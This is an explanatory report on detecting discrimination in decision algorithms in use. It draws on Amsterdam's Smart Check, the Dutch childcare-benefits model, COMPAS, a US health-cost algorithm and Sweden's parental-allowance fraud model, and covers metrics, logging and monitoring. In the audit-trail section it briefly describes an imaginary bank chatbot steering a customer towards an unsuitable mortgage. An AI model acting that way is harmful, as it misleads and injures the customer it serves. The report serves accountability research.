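# Monitoring and Auditing Decision Algorithms in Use, and What to Do When Discrimination Is Found

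## What is an audit of an algorithm in use, and why is testing before launch not enough?

An algorithm audit is a bounded examination of a decision system against stated criteria, ending in findings. A decision system is software that makes or materially shapes decisions about people, such as which benefit claims an office investigates, which job applicants a firm interviews, or which defendants a court releases before trial. These systems range from scoring rules that fit on a page to machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. The provider builds or sells the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. For example, a city that buys a fraud model from a software firm is a deployer.

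Developers do most of their testing before launch, on historical data. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that many of these systems' most consequential behaviours emerge only in use. Missing them can do serious harm. In the Netherlands, officials working with a childcare-benefits algorithm falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, and the government resigned over this in 2021 (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

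### A model that picks benefit claims to check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a useful example because the city disclosed so much about it. The welfare department wanted to investigate fewer applicants for social assistance and find more faulty applications among those it investigated. Its model used 15 pieces of information about each application, none of them an explicit record of gender or racial background, to calculate a risk score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. A high score alone was not enough to deny anyone benefits.

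The model was trained on old applications that caseworkers had marked as worth investigating or not, to find which characteristics went with each mark. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run tests on real outcomes, warned that if caseworkers had been more likely to suspect foreigners, the model could learn the same bias. The city admitted that the marking was open to subjective interpretation.

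### Assessment, monitoring, audit and investigation

People use "audit" loosely for almost any review of an algorithm. It helps to distinguish four activities, because they happen at different times and produce different results.

| Activity | Who usually does it | When | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Provider or deployer | Before launch, or before a major change | A forecast of benefits and risks, with planned safeguards |
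| Monitoring | Deployer or provider, often with automatic tools | Continuously or at regular intervals during use | A series of measurements, and warnings when they move |
| Audit | Internal team, outside auditor, regulator, researchers or journalists | On a set date or after a trigger | Findings against stated criteria |
| Legal investigation | Regulator, equality body or court | After a complaint or a suspected breach | A decision on whether someone broke the law, often with an order or penalty |

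An impact assessment describes the effects a system is expected to have. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) includes a sample assessment of a system that reviews applications for social benefits. The sample lists shorter waiting times as an advantage and repeating past approval patterns as a risk. It includes a plan to address that risk by updating the model as housing-benefit policy changes, but readers cannot tell from such an assessment whether the plan worked.

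Monitoring and auditing overlap. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the traditional periodic audit as a snapshot and propose "continuous auditing", in which software checks a system against norms and standards in nearly real time. They think it suits internal audit teams best, because it needs constant access to the system. Under the definitions used here, that is monitoring, because the measurement has no fixed end, while an audit ends with signed findings. Some audits are compulsory. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a bias audit before using AI to screen staff.

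An audit's findings may never be made public. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a model that scored children for risk in a national alert system in Latin America. The auditors found that officials presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, while the model actually estimated how close the child was to one administrative intervention. They recommended explaining this to every user. The ministry and the international funder had the report in March 2020 but never published it.

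A court can order changes that an auditor can only recommend, but it rules only on the legal question before it. In 2020 a Dutch court held that the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful because it violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling was not based on discrimination, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, conclude that little can be inferred from it about automated fraud detection in general.

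### Discrimination, and evidence of it

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, happens when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

Discrimination by decision systems is mostly indirect, because results can still differ by race when developers leave race out of the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a bank whose model links a certain postcode to loan defaults. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, it acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for that origin, and refusing loans there harms people who share it. He also describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s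 to sort applications based on its earlier admissions decisions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the human selectors had done the same.

A gap between groups is evidence of discrimination, but not yet a legal finding of it. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines On Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the US federal guidance on hiring tests, a procedure that has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer justifies it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a ranking can correlate with gender simply because gender correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education. Conversely, a model can show no gap on average and still rank women below men with identical qualifications. An auditor who has measured a gap therefore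 still has to ask what produced it, whether the procedure's purpose justifies it, and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that the system selects. If an employer's model picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interview, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The impact ratio is the rate at which a group gets the favourable outcome, divided by the rate for the best-treated group. For women in this example, it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

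That number is the threshold in the American "four-fifths rule." Under the rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is exactly four-fifths, but if 39 had been selected instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and fall below the threshold. The rule is a rule of thumb and a crude threshold for action. The EEOC (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work) has moved to drop it. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines containing the rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

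In a fraud check, the favourable outcome is not being flagged. In the city's data, Amsterdam's original model flagged 53.04 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 per cent of Dutch applicants, leaving 46.96 and 65.42 per cent unflagged. Dividing the first unflagged share by the second gives an impact ratio of about 0.72.

Selection rates don't measure whether the selections were right. The false positive rate measures one kind of error, the share of people who had done nothing to warrant investigation but whom the system flagged anyway. For the same Amsterdam model, this rate was 43.88 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86 per cent for Dutch applicants. The false negative rate is the share of people who did warrant investigation but whom the system missed.

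A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. If a score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of reoffending for white defendants, it has to mean 80 per cent for Black defendants too. Otherwise a judge would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

### The COMPAS dispute

A system generally cannot meet all of these measures at once, although each sounds reasonable. This became widely known through the argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

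COMPAS rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as higher risk and follows 7,214 defendants for two years. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new offence on record, 805 had been rated higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.85 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23.45 per cent, or 349 of 1,488. Among defendants who did reoffend, 47.72 per cent of white defendants and 27.99 per cent of Black defendants had received a low score, which counts as a false negative.

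Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score predicted equally well for both groups, and that "a given COMPAS score translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism" (quoted in *Fairness in machine learning*, 2020). ProPublica's own tables support this fairly well. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

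Both sides had their sums right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts on record again a decade later. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation. Write *p* for the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends; PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend; and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then, in any group,

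$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

In the Broward data, the base rate *p* was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Suppose a score has a PPV of 60 per cent in both groups, which Northpointe would call fair, and misses 35 per cent of reoffenders in both. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. As long as the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, equal PPV forces a gap in at least one of the error rates, even if nobody has deliberately biased the score.

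Critics also attacked ProPublica's numbers on other grounds, with less effect. Some thought the cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance persisted at a cut-off of 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also distorted the PPV but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

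A deeper problem, which *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) stresses, is that the data record new arrests, not new crimes. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing, and a score that is well calibrated to arrests reproduces that bias. The equation still holds, but one of the numbers in it may not measure reoffending accurately.

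Amsterdam ran into the same conflict. Its first model had a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants. But 39.60 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose a third measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. This was a defensible political choice. An audit has to state its criteria because without them, Vadlamani and colleagues observe, two analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions.

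### What changes after launch

Amsterdam tested its model before launch on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and found that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Developers reweighted the training data until the gap almost disappeared. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city also hired consultants and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. In the Dutch government's public algorithm register, the city listed its bias analysis as one of the advantages of the new approach.

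The bias then reversed during a live pilot from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them. The city announced in November that it would shelve the pilot.

Part of the explanation is that the people in the test differed from the real applicants. Caseworkers had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged around 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. A cut-off tuned to the training cases will flag far too many real applicants. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, and nobody seems to have established its cause.

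Even if the test population matches the real one at launch, the real one will change. Basu and Das (2025), in *The Fair Game*, describe a hiring model that a multinational uses for years while the labour market changes, and the pool of applicants with it. The same happens with a benefits model when a factory closes and people who have never claimed before start to apply.

Organisations also update their models, so a test of last year's version may not hold for this year's. Minkkinen and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning in use may comply at one moment and not the next. A change meant to fix one bias can also worsen another. When Amsterdam reweighted its data to protect applicants with a migration background, the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

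A pre-launch test usually examines an algorithm's scores, but applicants are affected by the final decisions, and the caseworkers involved may ignore the scores, rely on them, or come to trust them more over time. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes officials who "rubber stamp" the computer's advice because they lack the time or skill to do otherwise, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. To detect this, auditors have to follow real cases from start to finish. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) did so for a public employment agency, using five years of actual decisions, and found few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use to compare with its own.

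Officials can also start using a score for a purpose nobody tested it for. Judges have used COMPAS to help decide who enters drug treatment, who goes home before trial and who gets a long sentence, according to ProPublica. Chouldechova notes that a high risk score may bring a benefit when officials use it to direct help, but brings a penalty when they use it to set bail. A false positive rate that is acceptable for offering people a place on a course may therefore be too high for deciding whether to lock them up.

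The last cause is the hardest to see from inside the organisation, because the system's own decisions shape the data it later learns from. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example from policing: officers patrol an immigrant neighbourhood more heavily and record more crime there, and the police then use those statistics to justify sending more officers. Fraud checks can work the same way. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are faulty in both the north and the south of a city, and the office checks 200 claims in the north and 100 in the south. It will find about ten faulty claims in the north and five in the south. A model that learns from the number of proven cases will treat the north as twice as risky, and the office will check even more claims there next year. The office could discover the mistake by dividing the number of faulty claims found by the number checked in each area, but only if it has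 recorded both numbers.

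## How has discrimination by systems in use come to light?

In the best-known cases, people outside the organisation exposed the discrimination, often years after it began. A privacy regulator exposed it in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and academic researchers did in American health care. In Sweden, journalists exposed it after an inspectorate's warning had no effect. The organisations already had, or could easily have got, most of the figures that would have revealed each problem.

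### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive state money towards the cost of childcare. Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the tax administration, pays it out, claims it back and checks that parents follow the rules. For this work it used data from the population register, including nationality, according to a July 2020 investigation report by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority.

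Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that the tax administration should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, because a second nationality has no bearing on a claim for childcare benefit. In May 2018 its systems still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that, from March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, Toeslagen also used applicants' nationality for an indicator in the risk classification model that helped staff choose claims to check.

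The families felt the harm first, but a parent accused of fraud could not see that nationality had been used to calculate a score. Zuiderveen Borgesius regards this as a general problem, because people who cannot tell why a system made a decision about them can hardly judge whether it discriminated. The regulator could examine the model, but its report appeared more than four years after Toeslagen began using nationality in the model and 21 months after it stopped.

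A letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) records that the minister responsible accepted the conclusions. The authority did not impose a penalty for almost 17 months. Its spokesperson told Computable that it needed more time to draw up a sanction and lacked the staff. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million on 7 December 2021. A timeline of Dutch privacy fines by the law firm Holla (2023) lists another fine, of €3.7 million, in April 2022 for the tax administration's register of suspected fraud, which contained incorrect data and had no legal basis.

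IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the DPA, in English, as calling the processing of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper". The DPA imposed the fine under data protection law because Toeslagen had no lawful basis for processing the data in this way. An investigator can prove that from a list of the model's inputs, without calculating how often the model selected people of each nationality.

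Toeslagen could have drawn up such a list every year and asked a lawyer to justify each input. It could also have compared how often it selected claims from people of each nationality for checking, and how often those checks found something wrong. Nobody seems to have done either. Staff who had missed a deletion deadline by more than four years were probably not reviewing the model's use of nationality. They had also chosen nationality as an indicator, so a difference between nationalities may have looked to them like the model working as intended. When it imposed the 2022 fine, the authority blamed years of widespread carelessness and negligence by the tax administration, the ministry's senior officials and the minister.

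The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), is still supervising the tax administration. In August 2025 it asked for a plan to test the administration's selection tools against the rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The AP's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a letter from March, describes the tax administration as being under intensified supervision.

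### Health-care cost as a stand-in for illness

In the American case, the fault lay in what the model predicted. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for additional care. Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in a 2019 study in *Science*, and *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) summarises the result. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs, which the health systems treated as a guide to how much care the patient needed. But less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

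Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one had $9,000 of treatment last year and the other had $6,000 because she found it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts cost from past spending will rank her as lower risk, so she will miss out on extra care. Across all patients, replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The second figure is a calculation, not a result observed at a hospital that changed its model.

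It is hard to say when the harm began, because each health system that buys a commercial product starts using it separately. There is also no obvious first complainant. Unlike a parent accused of fraud, who knows that something has happened, a patient whom the algorithm passes over may never learn that extra care was available.

A hospital could have found the problem by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, for instance by counting their chronic conditions. This would have tested whether the score was calibrated to need. The more usual check, which compares predicted costs with actual costs, would probably have raised no concern because the model was good at predicting costs, which Ragnedda and Ruiu describe as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

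The choice of target probably explains why nobody ran the better check. Costs are easy to measure and the data are plentiful, and an organisation that has chosen to predict cost tends to judge the model by how well it does so. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the same problem in hiring. A company might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage, even when they do the job better.

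Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. Someone would then have had to defend using cost as a proxy for need, but the record would not have shown how far the two differed. An auditor who never compared them in the data might have accepted a plausible written defence.

### Twelve years of fraud selection in Sweden

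Sweden's temporary parental allowance pays parents who take time off work to look after a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, used machine learning to choose which applicants to investigate. Amnesty International says the system started in 2013 at the latest, according to National Technology News' *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*. Most of the later dates come from Lighthouse Reports (2024) and from letters from IMY, Sweden's data protection authority.

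| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 or earlier | The agency starts using machine learning to flag applicants |
| 2016 | Sweden's Integrity Committee calls the practice "citizen profiling" and warns of extreme risks to personal integrity |
| 2018 | The ISF, an inspectorate that supervises the agency, finds that the model does not treat applicants equally; the agency rejects the finding |
| 2020 | The agency's own data protection officer questions whether the system is legal |
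| October 2021 | Lighthouse Reports asks for records and the agency refuses |
| November 2024 | Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet publish their analysis |
| June 2025 | IMY opens an inquiry |
| Summer 2025 | The agency stops using the model |
| November 2025 | IMY closes its case without a ruling |

The agency therefore had a warning from its own supervisor seven years before it withdrew the model. According to Amnesty International USA, the data protection officer objected that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people at all.

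Getting the data took the journalists three years. The agency refused nearly all their requests, including one for figures it had already published in its annual reports. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the journalists eventually asked the inspectorate for the dataset behind its 2018 report, and the inspectorate released the same data the agency had refused to hand over.

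The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample makes the data especially useful because it gives an estimate of how often each group makes mistakes on its applications. Checks on people the model selected provide no information about those it left alone.

Lighthouse Reports compared groups on several measures. Each figure in the table is the first group's rate divided by the second group's. The "rate of wrong flags" is the false positive rate.

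| Groups compared | Rate of selection | Rate of wrong flags | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | more than 1.5 | more than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.31 | more than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | more than 3 | 1.09 |

The result for women is the hardest to defend. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model flagged them more often, and those flags were less often correct. For people with a foreign background the measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS. The model wrongly flagged more of them, but its flags were also more often correct, which the agency could cite in its defence. Even so, they made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes.

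Lighthouse Reports acknowledges several limits to its analysis. The data were seven years old at publication. The error rates are estimates, because the journalists had to extrapolate from samples to all 977,730 applicants. They could not analyse women with a foreign background separately. And since the agency never disclosed the model's inputs, nobody outside the agency knows what caused the gaps. The agency did not dispute the figures or the method. It argued that being selected for investigation is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That argument is weak, since payments can be delayed during the investigation.

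The routine measurement here was to compare the flagged group with the random sample. The agency had both groups, and its inspectorate had done the comparison for it in 2018. The agency replied that it was unclear whether the inspectorate's tests were accepted ways of testing equal treatment, then designed its own procedure.

That procedure first compares each group's share of the flagged cases with its share of the random sample. A group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. These limits allow large changes. Men made up 43.94 per cent of the random sample, so their share of the flagged cases could fall to about 22 per cent before the test failed, when the model would be selecting about 3.5 women for every man. Only a group that fails goes on to a second test, which it fails if its share of the flagged cases differs by more than 10 percentage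 points from its share of the correct flags. If a group fails both tests, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway. When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only people with higher education failed the first test, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second, so the agency would have had no reason to change anything.

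IMY's inquiry began with the journalists' work. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse Reports article and asked the agency what data it used, for what purpose, and whether it had assessed the risks to privacy. The agency answered on 5 September 2025 that it had taken the model out of use a little over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case, explaining in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) that the processing it had meant to examine had stopped. It did not rule on whether the model had been legal or discriminatory. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* links the withdrawal to IMY's intervention. The timing makes that plausible, though IMY's decision gives no reason for the withdrawal.

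The agency's reluctance was not unusual. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven Swedish agencies, including this one, and concluded that they are well prepared to deal with complaints of ethnic discrimination but seldom look for problems that nobody has reported. The full Swedish text, Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), suggests that complaints reveal little. The agencies could name only two cases decided between 2015 and 2025 in which anyone had proved ethnic discrimination. Some took the small number of complaints as a reason not to investigate further.

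Several agencies were also unsure what data protection law allowed them to do with information about people's origins, and most had not tried to find out. The Social Insurance Agency had occasionally compared how often it rejected claims from people born in Sweden and people born abroad, but only the police, of the seven agencies, had used such comparisons to look for discrimination.

According to Riksrevisionen, the Social Insurance Agency screens its selection profiles in advance and removes or adjusts indicators that might discriminate. This should catch something like the Dutch nationality indicator, but it may well miss a gap like the one for women, which can come from a combination of inputs that each look harmless. The Public Employment Service screens its models in a similar way, partly to see whether they favour or disadvantage particular groups. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens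 AI-profilering* (2026) reported that IMY opened an inquiry into that agency too in November 2026, to establish whether it uses AI lawfully in deciding what help unemployed people get, and whether it has told them about it.

### A study of 480 incidents

Three cases are too few to show how often organisations find their own failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find out using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. From 1,365 records, they kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of systems in use, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit. The remaining 480 incidents were of many kinds, including discrimination.

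Software then searched the reports and the database's own fields for signs that each organisation had done what the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute, require. It counted words about recalls or shutdowns, for example, as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system. Each incident received one of four codes for each rule that applied: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence. The researchers leave checking these codes against expert judgement to future work.

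Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court proceedings brought the other 456 to light. There was at least partial evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires in 21 of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves (87.5 per cent), but in only 24 of the other 456 (5.3 per cent). This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Mumtaz and colleagues infer that monitoring is a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly contributes to it.

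The coding undermines this inference. To decide whether there was evidence of monitoring, the researchers looked for words about monitoring and at how the incident was detected. An incident that the organisation's own monitoring had caught therefore automatically counted as having evidence of monitoring. Some of the gap between 87.5 and 5.3 per cent follows from these definitions, and the published figures don't show how much.

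Public reports can also leave out monitoring that existed. The Swedish agency had an equal-treatment procedure but refused to disclose its results, so someone coding the case from early news stories would have found no trace of it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents may reflect poor reporting rather than a failure to act, but they treat missing evidence differently under the two laws they apply. They class 92.2 per cent of the 219 incidents relevant to the GDPR as having insufficient evidence, yet count 77.1 per cent of incidents as non-compliant with the AI Act because they found no evidence of monitoring.

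The word "non-compliant" is also misleading because, for most of these incidents, the study measures how closely an organisation's visible conduct resembled rules that did not yet bind it. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so no organisation could have broken the Act in the first four years of the sample. The Act's monitoring duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, and Ragnedda and Ruiu reported in August 2026 that a political agreement had postponed high-risk requirements under the Act.

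How incidents enter the database matters most for the claim that outsiders detect 95 per cent of them. Public databases depend on media reports and submissions from the public (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). A fault that a company finds and fixes quietly will rarely get in. Suppose companies have 1,000 failures and catch 600, but only 12 of those become public, while outsiders expose 228 of the other 400. The database would hold 240 incidents, and companies would have detected only 5 per cent of them, despite catching 60 per cent of all their failures.

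Figures from inside companies look different. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, so automatic monitors must have caught most of the rest. But those services are easier to monitor automatically, because a crash or a slow response shows up in the system's logs. Discrimination is spread over many decisions that each look ordinary, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that providers and deployers may be unable to detect such diffuse harms.

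The study is better evidence of how the public learns about discrimination. Outsiders brought nearly all of these incidents to light, and other well-known cases are similar. Press reports or customers' complaints prompted the reviews of Dutch student grant checks and of the Apple Card, and researchers exposed the racial gap in US tax audits. The system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5 per cent of the 480 incidents, typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

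Mumtaz and colleagues also use the 24 internally detected incidents to project that better monitoring could raise compliance with the EU's rules from below 10 to above 85 per cent, but they warn that this is not a causal estimate. The organisations behind those incidents may have been better run than others. To find out whether monitoring itself helps, researchers would need to sample systems in use instead of scandals, examine each organisation's internal records, and compare how long discrimination lasted in systems with and without monitoring.

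## How can a system in use be monitored for discrimination?

An organisation can monitor a system by recording its decision about each person and comparing groups as the records build up. This is difficult because the organisation usually learns the outcome only for the people it selected, and because an ordinary statistical test repeated every week will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. Outsiders seldom see the records, but they can collect complaints and look for groups that complain more than their size would suggest.

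### What to record

Lighthouse Reports could test the Swedish fraud model only because the agency had recorded which people the model chose and which were picked at random. Anyone monitoring a system needs similar records for everyone it scores, including the people it doesn't select.

| What to record | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and cut-off | Whether a gap appeared when somebody changed the system |
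| The inputs as they stood on the day | Whether the same inputs still give the same score, and which of them drive a gap |
| The score, and whether it led to a flag | How often the system selects people from each group |
| Why staff checked the case: the score, a tip-off or random choice | Whether the results of checks represent everyone or only the people the model suspected |
| The human decision, and whether the official had seen the score | Whether staff follow the score more readily for one group |
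| The later outcome, with its date | How often the system was wrong |

Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which, and many organisations have no record of race or origin.

It is easy to forget to record the model version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which version was answering customers that day, what settings it had, who approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations these facts are scattered across engineering logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes keeping approvals, waivers and technical changes in a single chronological record where nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. One common way to make changes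 detectable is to give each entry a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so that changing one entry breaks all the codes after it.

The record was designed for language models, but it is just as necessary for a fraud score. Suppose a benefits office updates its model in July, and the flag rate for one group rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The update may have caused the rise, or the mix of applicants may have changed. If the office has kept the old version and everyone's inputs, it can find out by running both versions on the same applicants.

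A log this thorough contains detailed data about every claimant. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging people's data raises privacy concerns even when an organisation replaces names with pseudonyms, because researchers have studied ways to work out who the people are. An office therefore has to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it.

### Outcomes that nobody checked

A benefits office finds out whether a claim was faulty only if it checks the claim. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of pretrial release, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

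The effect on error rates can be large. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, of which 50 are faulty. The system flags 100 claims from A, of which 30 are faulty, and 200 from B, of which 40 are faulty. The actual false positive rate is 7.4 per cent for A (70 of 950 claims that are not faulty) and 16.8 per cent for B (160 of 950).

The office cannot see this large gap between the groups, because it doesn't know that 950 claims in each group are sound. If it uses only the claims it checked, every sound claim in its data is one that the system flagged, so the false positive rate comes out at 100 per cent for both groups. The false negative rate comes out at zero for both, because nobody checked the claims that the system did not flag.

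The most reliable remedy is to check some unflagged claims at random. If the office checks one in ten, it will examine 90 from A and 80 from B, and find about two faulty claims from A and one from B. Multiplying by ten gives the right totals, 20 and 10. These estimates are rough, though, because they rest on so few cases, and one more faulty claim in B's sample would double B's estimate. The office also has to investigate people it has no reason to suspect.

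An easier remedy is to predict the missing outcomes with a second model, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) develops. This is risky when the person deciding knew something that isn't in the records. Suppose a judge releases young defendants only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and nobody writes this down. Those released will do well, and a model that learns from them will wrongly predict that those kept in jail would have done equally well.

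Comparing selection rates avoids the problem, because the office knows whom it flagged and whom it did not. The office can also calculate these rates the same day, without waiting for investigations to finish. The monitoring methods below therefore start with flags.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level accepts a 5 per cent risk of error. If a system flags two groups at the same underlying rate, chance will still produce a gap large enough to raise an alarm one time in 20. That may be acceptable for a single audit. But an office that runs 52 independent weekly tests on a perfectly even-handed system will get at least one false alarm with probability

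$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

The risk of a false alarm rises more slowly when each test uses all the data collected so far instead of only that week's new cases. But anyone who keeps testing for long enough will eventually get a false alarm.

The office could make each test stricter by dividing the 5 per cent by 52, which gives each week's test a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, but it would then miss real problems. Suppose the office handles 200 people from each group a week, and the system flags 14 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A. The stricter test has about a 3 per cent chance of detecting the gap in any one week, so detection takes more than seven months on average. Most of this delay arises because each test uses only that week's data.

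Some monitoring tools use a simple threshold instead of a statistical test. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a program that reads decisions as they arrive, recalculates the gap between groups and issues a warning whenever the gap exceeds a limit set by the user. They tried it on the COMPAS data and on a public EU database where large online platforms must explain their content moderation decisions.

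The program showed that software alone handled more than 90 per cent of moderation decisions on Italian and English content in Google's Play Store throughout December 2025. For German, the share often fell below 80 per cent but approached 100 per cent at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that there may be too few moderators fluent in some languages. An annual audit would probably have missed the weekend pattern by averaging the figures.

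A plain threshold works well with large numbers but badly with small ones. If an office has seen 50 people from each group and flags both at a true rate of 10 per cent, the measured gap will exceed five percentage points about 40 per cent of the time. FairMon lets users pull early estimates towards a value chosen in advance, which reduces false warnings but doesn't limit their number over a year.

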